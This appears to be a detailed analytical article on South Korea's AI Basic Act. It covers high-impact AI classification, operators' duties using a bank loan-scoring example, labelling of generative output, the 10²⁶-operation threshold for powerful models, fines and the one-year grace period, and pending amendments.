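| (e) Nuclear power | Safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities |
| (f) Biometrics | Analysis of faces, fingerprints, irises and similar data for criminal investigations or arrests |
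| (g) Decisions about individuals | Judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening |
| (h) Transport | Main operation and management of vehicles, facilities and transport systems |
| (i) Public services | Decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking eligibility or collecting charges |
| (j) Education | Assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school |
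| (k) Other | Further areas that the president adds by decree |

Area (f) covers facial recognition only for investigations and arrests, so a system like the one planned for airports in the 2019 strategy might count only as a public-service decision under (i), if at all. Item (k) allows for more areas, but the ministry's guideline on operators' duties lists only the first ten.

Under the Act's definition, AI in a listed area must also meet a second condition to be high-impact. The ministry's guidelines provide separate criteria and examples for applying that condition in each sector. Eichen, however, reads the statute as suggesting that all AI in a listed area is high-impact and credits the guidelines with adding the second step. The ministry first issued the guidelines on the day the Act took effect and revised them a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and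 ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

Whether a medical device counts as high-impact AI depends on how the Digital Medical Products Act classifies it. For decisions about individuals, an operator considers whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision makes a major change to someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. In many sectors, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority examines its output and makes the final decision, but it probably is if that person mostly approves whatever the AI produces.

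Human review has two functions in the law. Operators of high-impact AI must arrange it, but a system with enough human review may not count as high-impact at all. In that case, the Article 34 duties to explain results and protect users do not apply either. This makes sense if the reviewer catches errors, but a company might add a reviewer mainly to escape the other duties.

Article 33 requires operators to carry out this assessment before offering a product. An operator that is unsure can ask the ministry for confirmation by sending it an overview of the service and other documents. The draft decree of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to reply, according to Asia Business Daily. Confirmation is optional, and a company that decides its AI is high-impact can carry out the duties without asking. Eichen describes the ministry's answer as administrative guidance that doesn't bind a court,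 so a favorable answer gives a company only limited protection if an injured person later sues.

### What operators must do

The duties differ a good deal in legal force.

| Duty | Legal basis | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Assess in advance whether the AI is high-impact | Act, Article 33(1) | Binding |
| Tell users in advance that the product or service uses high-impact AI | Act, Article 31(1) | Binding, with exceptions |
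| Set up and run a risk management plan | Act, Article 34(1)1 | Binding |
| Set up a plan to explain results, the main criteria and the training data | Act, Article 34(1)2 | Binding, as far as technically possible |
| Set up and run a user protection plan | Act, Article 34(1)3 | Binding |
| Arrange human management and supervision | Act, Article 34(1)4 | Binding |
| Document these measures and keep the records for five years | Act, Article 34(1)5; decree, Article 27(2) | Binding |
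| Publish the main points and the supervisor's name and contact details | Decree, Article 27(1) | Binding, except for trade secrets |
| Follow the ministry's detailed notice on these measures | Act, Article 34(2) | Recommendation |
| Give a deploying operator the material it needs | Decree, Article 27(4) | Effort by the developing operator |
| Assess the effect on people's basic rights | Act, Article 35(1) | Effort |

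The National AI Strategy Committee can add further measures under Article 34(1)6. Under Article 34(3), measures a company has taken under certain other laws count towards these duties.

In practice, each kind of operator handles the part of the system it controls. A developer looks for risks in the design, data and training, while a deploying operator watches for misuse, complaints and especially vulnerable customers. For human oversight, the developer must build in an emergency stop, and the deploying operator must be able to pause or disable the system. The "kill switches" proposed in 2019 are now among the law's practical requirements, at least for high-impact AI.

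The science ministry's legally non-binding guideline, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, makes these duties fairly flexible. A company can give detailed explanations for results that seriously affect someone's rights and general ones for the rest. It doesn't need a new department or someone watching the system around the clock, and existing staff can handle oversight if they have clear authority to intervene. The company does need a procedure for handling user objections, such as having a human expert review the decision again.

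The impact assessment duty is weaker still, because under Article 35 a company need only "make efforts" to carry one out. In an assessment, the company identifies the people affected, the constitutional rights involved and the likely harm, and records how it will reduce that harm. State bodies must give priority to products whose suppliers have done an assessment (the ministry's impact assessment guideline reproduces the article). This may persuade a company that sells software to a city government, but it gives little incentive to a bank whose customers are private individuals.

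Even the binding duties lack some detail. The ministry published a draft of its notice on high-impact duties in March 2026 but had not issued the final version by late October. The delay doesn't suspend any duty, because the ministry can only recommend that operators follow the notice, but companies are preparing for requirements that may still change.

### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants. Area (g) names loan screening, so the system meets the first condition. The second depends on the loan and on how the bank uses the score. Someone refused a mortgage can lose a home, which is a more serious and less reversible harm than being refused a small overdraft. If the score largely decides the outcome, most ordinary lending probably counts as high-impact. The bank has to record its assessment before it starts, and can ask the ministry if it is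 unsure.

**When the bank buys the system**, the supplier is the developing operator, and the bank is a deploying operator if its lending counts as an AI service. The ministry's guideline supports this reading, because under it a company that buys a system and only runs it still needs a plan for operating risks. Under Article 27(3) of the decree, however, a deploying operator is treated as having taken any measures on risk, explanation and user protection that its supplier has already taken, as long as the deploying operator has not significantly changed the system. The bank would still have to supervise the system, keep records and publish the required information.

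Eichen doubts that this exempts the bank completely and thinks the bank must work the supplier's measures into its own procedures. The decree's wording is more favorable to the bank, and the decree ranks above the guideline. A careful bank would follow Eichen's reading anyway, because its supplier cannot know how branch staff will use the score. The bank may have trouble getting the documents, since the supplier only has to make an effort to provide them.

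**The bank builds the system.** The bank has no supplier's work to rely on, so if the Act applies, it has to do everything itself, from documenting the training data to testing the system and handling complaints. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) classes a similar company, which develops generative AI and provides loan screening, as both a developing and a deploying operator. A bank that builds its scoring tool on another company's general-purpose model is in much the same position, because the guideline treats that as a significant change of purpose, which makes the bank a developer.

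When a loan officer makes the final decision, the system is generally not high-impact, and the duties in Article 34 do not apply, if the officer has the authority to disagree with the system's score, looks at the application and sometimes does disagree. If the officer approves nearly every recommendation within seconds, the duties apply in full, regardless of who makes the decision under the bank's rules.

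Financial regulation complicates this last case. Revised guidelines for AI in finance, which took effect on 22 June 2026, make employees responsible for final decisions (Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026)). A bank could cite them as proof that people decide its loans, but the ministry's test is about whether people examine the decision, which being responsible for it doesn't establish. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, has said that the criteria need to be clearer where staff consult an AI score, because someone has to establish how much the score influenced the result. One reasonable measure of that influence would be how often officers overrule the system.

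### Does the bank provide AI or loans?

All of this assumes that the bank is an operator. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reported that Kang, at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, warned that a bank could argue otherwise. The bank could say that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it is neither a developing nor a deploying operator. It might then not even have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang wanted the government to rule out this reading, because people who don't know that AI was involved can hardly challenge the result.

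Read literally, the definitions could cover a bank that buys a scoring system but not one that builds the same system for its own use. A developing operator must "provide" AI, and the bank that builds its own system provides it to nobody else. A deploying operator must use AI from a developing operator, and in this case there is no developing operator. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended to treat the two banks differently.

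On balance, the text and the guidelines still favour covering the bank. Article 34 applies to both high-impact AI and services that use it, and lending based on an AI score fits that description. The Act also names loan screening, which lenders often do for themselves, so the bank's reading would leave that entry with little effect. According to Eichen, the guidelines exclude internal use for experiments, testing or reference, but the bank is using the AI to decide on real applications.

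The notice duty is less certain. According to Shin & Kim's summary of Article 23 of the decree, operators need not give notice if they use the AI solely for internal business purposes. This exception supports the view that the Act covers the bank, because it would be unnecessary if internal use always fell outside the Act. But it also gives the bank a second argument for not telling applicants. Eichen thinks the notice duty probably does apply when an operator uses a high-impact system to provide a service. Deciding on an applicant's loan is not an internal matter in the ordinary sense, but the bank can still argue that it is until the government amends the text or a court decides.

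The Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents large companies, raised the same problem on 29 October 2026, when it announced that it had sent the ministry 19 requests for changes. It complained that in-house AI may face the same regulation as services for customers. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reported that companies increasingly build AI for their own staff and share it with affiliates, and that the Act has no clear rule on whether this makes them operators. Affiliates are separate legal entities, so a parent company that gives them a tool may well be "providing" AI.

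The FKI is right about the uncertainty but probably overstates the burden. The high-impact duties don't apply to an ordinary in-house assistant that summarises documents, and the exception for internal business use can also remove the notice and labelling requirements. It is less clear whether the exception covers tools shared between affiliates, so the FKI's request for a rule on these is reasonable.

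Kang's and the FKI's positions are closer than they seem. The FKI asked for lighter treatment only for in-house AI that is not high-impact, and for secure sharing within a corporate group to count as internal use. Kang wants the rules to depend on who is affected rather than where the company runs the software. A single amendment could satisfy both by exempting internal tools unless they help decide something important about a person.

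Other requests concern how the duties work in practice:

- If one company turns another's general business AI into a high-impact service, the company that changed the use should manage the risks. The ministry's guideline already points this way, but the FKI wants it settled in law.
- Developers should have to give deploying operators their plans on risk, explanation and user protection, in place of publishing them. Companies would publish little anyway, the FKI says, because so much of the content is sensitive technical information.
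- The definition of generative AI should cover only systems meant to produce content such as text, images and video. The current wording might also include systems that output a score or a probability, which would matter to a bank.
- The ministry should state that predicting toxicity before clinical trials and analysing research data are not high-impact uses. Its guidelines exclude research tools but leave drug companies unsure which tools qualify.

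The second request would help the bank that buys its system, because the supplier could no longer withhold the documents. But loan applicants, journalists and consumer groups would lose the only description of the system that the law makes public, however limited it is.

### Insurance, investment and decisions after hiring

Kang also listed cases where a company may accept that it is an operator but not know whether its AI is high-impact. They all depend on area (g), which gives hiring and loan screening as examples of a wider category. CSET translates the first example as "employment", but the Korean word, *chaeyong*, means hiring, so an English reader could wrongly think that the Act names promotion and dismissal.

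There is still a strong case for including dismissal. It ends an existing contract and often an income, so it changes a person's rights at least as much as a rejected job application does. Promotion and pay decisions could plausibly be included too. The case is weaker for a tool that only suggests shift patterns, unless the shifts determine how much someone earns.

Insurance pricing is closer to lending because the AI evaluates an individual and the result sets what that person pays. A small difference in a travel insurance premium would hardly count as a significant effect, but a price that makes health cover unaffordable might. Automated investment fits least well, because a system that trades shares for a customer assesses markets more than the customer. It can still lose someone's savings, and a part of the service that decides which risks suit a customer looks much more like evaluating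 a person.

Kang asked the government to specify which tasks count as high-impact so that companies can predict whether theirs will, but she did not ask it to include all of these. She said some companies were considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but don't meet the legal definition. At the same seminar, Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said the Act doesn't deal adequately with compensation or with dividing responsibility between developers and the companies that run their systems. He said the government should work out how existing liability law and insurance could fill the gap. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation under the Act, but would have to seek damages under other laws.

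## Labelling, powerful models and penalties in the first year

The AI Basic Act's other duties concern unusually powerful models and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. According to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026), the government believed when the Act took effect that no service in Korea yet counted as high-impact AI and that no model in the world met the conditions for the powerful-model rules. The first belief is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own guidelines, under which a loan-scoring system probably counts as high-impact if staff approve nearly everything it recommends. But on the government's reading, only the labelling duties changed products from the first day.

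### What companies have to label

Article 31 contains three separate duties.

| Duty | When it applies | How a company can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance, Article 31(1) | The product or service uses generative or high-impact AI | Terms of use, a contract, a notice on the screen or a sign at the premises |
| Mark the output, Article 31(2) | Generative AI produced the output | A mark that people can perceive, or a machine-readable mark plus at least one notice in text or speech |
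| Mark realistic fakes, Article 31(3) | Sound, images or video that people can hardly tell from reality | A notice or label that users can clearly recognise |

A machine-readable mark is a digital watermark or an entry in a file's metadata, which software can detect but people normally can't. The ministry's guidelines, summarised in Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), also distinguish output that stays inside a service from output that leaves it. Inside a chatbot, an opening notice or a permanent logo is enough, and a game can identify an AI character through its name. Once a user downloads or shares the output, the mark has to be on the output itself.

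If an app makes a cartoon cat, an on-screen notice is enough while the cat stays in the app. If the user downloads it, the company can put the mark in the metadata, as long as it also tells the user at that moment. A realistic video of a politician needs a label that viewers can recognise, normally for the whole time it plays, and the company has to consider its main users' age and physical abilities. Artistic and creative works get more freedom, so a film's label can appear before or after the film, or be invisible. A company needs no notice or label where the use of AI is obvious.

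These duties apply only to operators. A YouTuber who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora is a user and has no such duties, and neither does a film studio that uses AI to make an actor look younger. Shin & Kim point out that the Act also provides no penalty for an outsider who removes a watermark before sharing the file. The rules therefore work better against careless companies than against people who intend to deceive. Other laws cover some of the worst cases. Election law bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and making sexual deepfakes for distribution can bring five years in prison.

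Companies have found the machine-readable option disappointing because they still have to add a notice, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026). The notice is sensible because people cannsee an invisible mark, but it reaches the person downloading the picture, who already knows that AI made it, and misses everyone who sees the picture later. A lawyer told 조 that the duty should fall on model developers, which can build in an invisible mark, instead of on the companies that use their models.

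In *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, a paper for the start-up network Startup Alliance, 정 (2026) adds that it is unclear how much AI editing turns a photograph into AI output, and that marks may not survive as files move between platforms. If the marks are lost, companies will pay for labelling that protects few people from fakes.

### The threshold for powerful models

Article 32 covers safety, and Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree defines which models it applies to. Shin & Kim give three conditions: training must have used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the model must use cutting-edge technology, and it must be likely to have a wide and significant effect on basic rights.

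The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ total operations used to train a model. A cluster performing 10²⁰ operations per second would reach that total in about 12 days. Some English accounts, including Min's, give the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed.

The operator of a model that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life cycle, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the science minister. The ministry's January 2026 guidelines add continuous monitoring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026). They also describe good practice for handling incidents and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses (Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues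 Package of Regulations* has a summary).

The government's general view in January 2026 was that no model qualified, but that may well be out of date. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so the ministry would probably have to ask them. It could still decide, under the other two conditions, that a model above the threshold doesn't qualify.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, although Korean officials called Korea's duties a world first. The EU rules require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is a tenth of Korea's. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the European figure beside its own, as well as a Californian law with the same threshold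 as Korea's. Korea's AI Safety Institute has also produced a guide to the EU's code of practice for such models (Chio, Song and colleagues, *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

Korea can claim to be first only among individual countries, since the EU is a union of countries and California is a state. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the ministry was not boasting.

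### From the September draft to the decree in force

Much of the criticism of the Act predates the final decree, so the order of the drafts matters. The ministry presented a first draft on 8 September 2025 and released draft notices and guidelines on 17 September. It published a revised draft on 12 November and took comments until 22 December. On 24 December, it announced that it would keep the text largely unchanged (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). President Lee signed the decree on 21 January 2026, a day before it took effect (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*).

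The article numbers moved up by one between the November and January versions, so the labelling rules went from Article 22 to 23 and the threshold for powerful models from 23 to 24.

At least one change was more than renumbering. Under the November draft, a foreign company would also have needed a domestic representative if the ministry had asked it for data about an AI incident. Under the final version, it instead needs one if it has been fined for disobeying a corrective order. This condition is much harder to meet, and a foreign company is unlikely to meet it while the ministry is holding back fines.

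### Orders, fines and the grace period

Article 40 lets the science minister investigate suspected breaches and issue corrective or suspension orders. Article 43 sets the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $20,300. Jie reported that only companies that ignore an order face a fine, but Shin & Kim went through the articles and found two breaches that can lead to a fine without an order.

| Breach | First penalty |
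|---|---|
| Failing to tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | Fine |
| Failing to appoint a required domestic representative | Fine |
| Failing to label output, including realistic fakes | Corrective order |
| Failing to carry out the high-impact duties | Corrective order |
| Disobeying an order | Fine |

Somewhat oddly, a company can be fined immediately for not disclosing that its chatbot uses AI, while one that releases realistic fakes without a label is first ordered to add one.

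The ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. Officials have said they may extend this grace period depending on international standards and the market. Companies still have to obey the Act in the meantime, since the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties.

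Industry had a good case for more time. CCIA asked for a pause in enforcement of at least six months and preferably a year, because it did not expect the decree and some 400 pages of guidelines before December 2025. In a Startup Alliance survey that month, 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready, according to the security analyst Seungmin Helen Lee. One lawmaker proposed waiting until January 2029. Companies got something close to the year-long pause CCIA preferred.

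### Is the law largely symbolic?

Min argued in 2025 that the September draft made the Act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". He objected to the delayed fines, their low maximum, the high computing threshold, and the rule that lets a company rely on its supplier's safety measures. He expected real oversight to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which a stronger regulator enforces.

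Most of what he criticised is still in the decree. He was less accurate in calling the grace period "multi-year", because the ministry had not yet fixed its length. The ministry has so far promised at least one year, and whether he proves right depends on what it does in January 2027.

The ministry responds that companies need guidance before punishment. Kim said that the Act had passed because Korea needed "a foundation to keep the discussion going", and that the ministry would work through smaller companies' problems with them at a support desk. This is persuasive for the first year, because the ministry published its guidelines on the day the duties began and could not reasonably fine companies that week for misreading them.

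It doesn't justify the low maximum fine, which will remain when the grace period ends. A foreign company needs a domestic representative once its revenue reaches 1 trillion won, and at that level the maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003 per cent of a year's revenue. In the EU, the same company could be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover for breaching the labelling rules, a thousand times as much. Lee compares the Korean maximum with the EU's highest fine, 35 million euros, but that fine applies to banned uses of AI, and the Korean Act bans none.

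A suspension order could hurt a company far more than the fine. But the fine for disobeying the order is also capped at 30 million won, so a company that considered only the money might ignore the order. Most Korean companies would probably obey anyway, because the ministry that issues the order also distributes computing power and research funds. It has less influence over large foreign companies.

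The EU has also given companies more time, but by postponing its duties for high-risk AI, which were due in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Other parts of the law went ahead, as 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*. On 2 August 2026 the EU's transparency duties began to apply, and the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.

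Korea's high-impact duties will therefore have been law for nearly two years when the EU's begin, but they are unlikely to be enforced in the first year. The EU put fewer duties into force but gave regulators the power to punish breaches. Its approach is clearer for companies, which know which rules can lead to fines and from what date. Korea's approach lets conscientious companies start early but gives others no reason to hurry. Lee recommends phased enforcement with higher penalties instead of a longer grace period. This proposal would bring Korea closer to the European model.

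### Questions, complaints and people harmed

Because investigations are reserved for exceptional cases, the first-year record consists mainly of companies' questions. The support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, 조 reports. Demand was heaviest at the start, and weekly consultations had fallen to a third, according to a ZDNet Korea headline from the end of March. Companies may have found their answers, or they may have stopped worrying once they understood that fines were far off. The number of enquiries doesn't measure how many companies comply.

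Civil-society groups are more concerned about people harmed by AI, for whom the Act provides no compensation. Human-rights lawyers cited by Lee also complain that the Act doesn't protect individuals from fraud or impersonation. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's vague wording would leave gaps and loopholes.

Lee's example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. This looks like the kind of human-rights violation covered by the ministry's exception to the grace period. But even full enforcement would do little for victims. The ministry could order xAI to label the pictures and fine it up to 30 million won if it refused, but a label would not make the pictures less humiliating. Victims have to rely on criminal law, which mainly targets the person who made or viewed the image.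 The EU has gone further with a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce such images without consent.

### The July amendment

The Assembly passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. Some of the changes, including the reorganisation of the National AI Strategy Committee, applied from 22 January 2026. The rest applied from 21 July, which some reports mistake for the date the Act itself took effect.

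The July changes concern public purchasing and vulnerable groups. State bodies must now consider AI products first when buying, and Shin & Kim describe a new procedure for confirming which products qualify. This partly meets the industry's demand for more government customers.

The amendment defines "vulnerable groups" unusually, as people who have difficulty using AI products and services, and requires the state to let them take part in making policy. The draft decree of May 2026 added women returning to work after a career break, job-seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small companies outside the capital region. These people may well miss the benefits of AI, but the amendment gives nothing new to someone whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a loan, because the definition doesn't cover that person.

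### Bills and the ministry's own draft

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers introduced nine more bills to amend the Act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The main ones come from President Lee's Democratic Party, the conservative People Power Party and the small left-wing Progressive Party.

| Subject | Lead sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety |
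| AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf | Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Make operators set an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems |
| Minor editing | Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Remove the labelling duty for uses such as colour correction and generated backgrounds |
| Division of labelling | Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Require machine-readable marks from developers and visible ones from the companies that use their models |
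| AI at work | Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Count AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel decisions as high-impact |

Ahn's bill would solve a real problem by assigning each company the kind of mark it can make. Jeon's bill would settle much of the uncertainty about decisions made after hiring. The sponsors of Kim Sung-won's bill argue that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate safety system for dangerous models. They overlook Article 32, but understandably, since the government itself believed that the article applied to nobody. State designation would also work differently from Article 32, because officials could act on the danger a model poses even if it has not passed a computing threshold.

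By 7 August, seven of the nine bills were before the Assembly's science committee and two were open for public comment. In late September the committee was still examining how to divide labelling duties, which left little time for a vote before the end of the year. The Assembly may well merge the bills, as it did with the 19 bills that became the Act.

The ministry is preparing amendments of its own. In late March 2026 it formed a 50-person study group with sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society, a broader mix than Moon's officials consulted in 2019. ZDNet Korea reported that a smaller group began turning the discussions into draft articles in September and is also looking at agents and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Where members disagree sharply, the smaller group may offer two or more versions of an article.

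The ministry planned to propose its changes in the last quarter of 2026. The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, leaving the Assembly little time to act. Without an extension, the ministry may have to start enforcing provisions it is already trying to rewrite.
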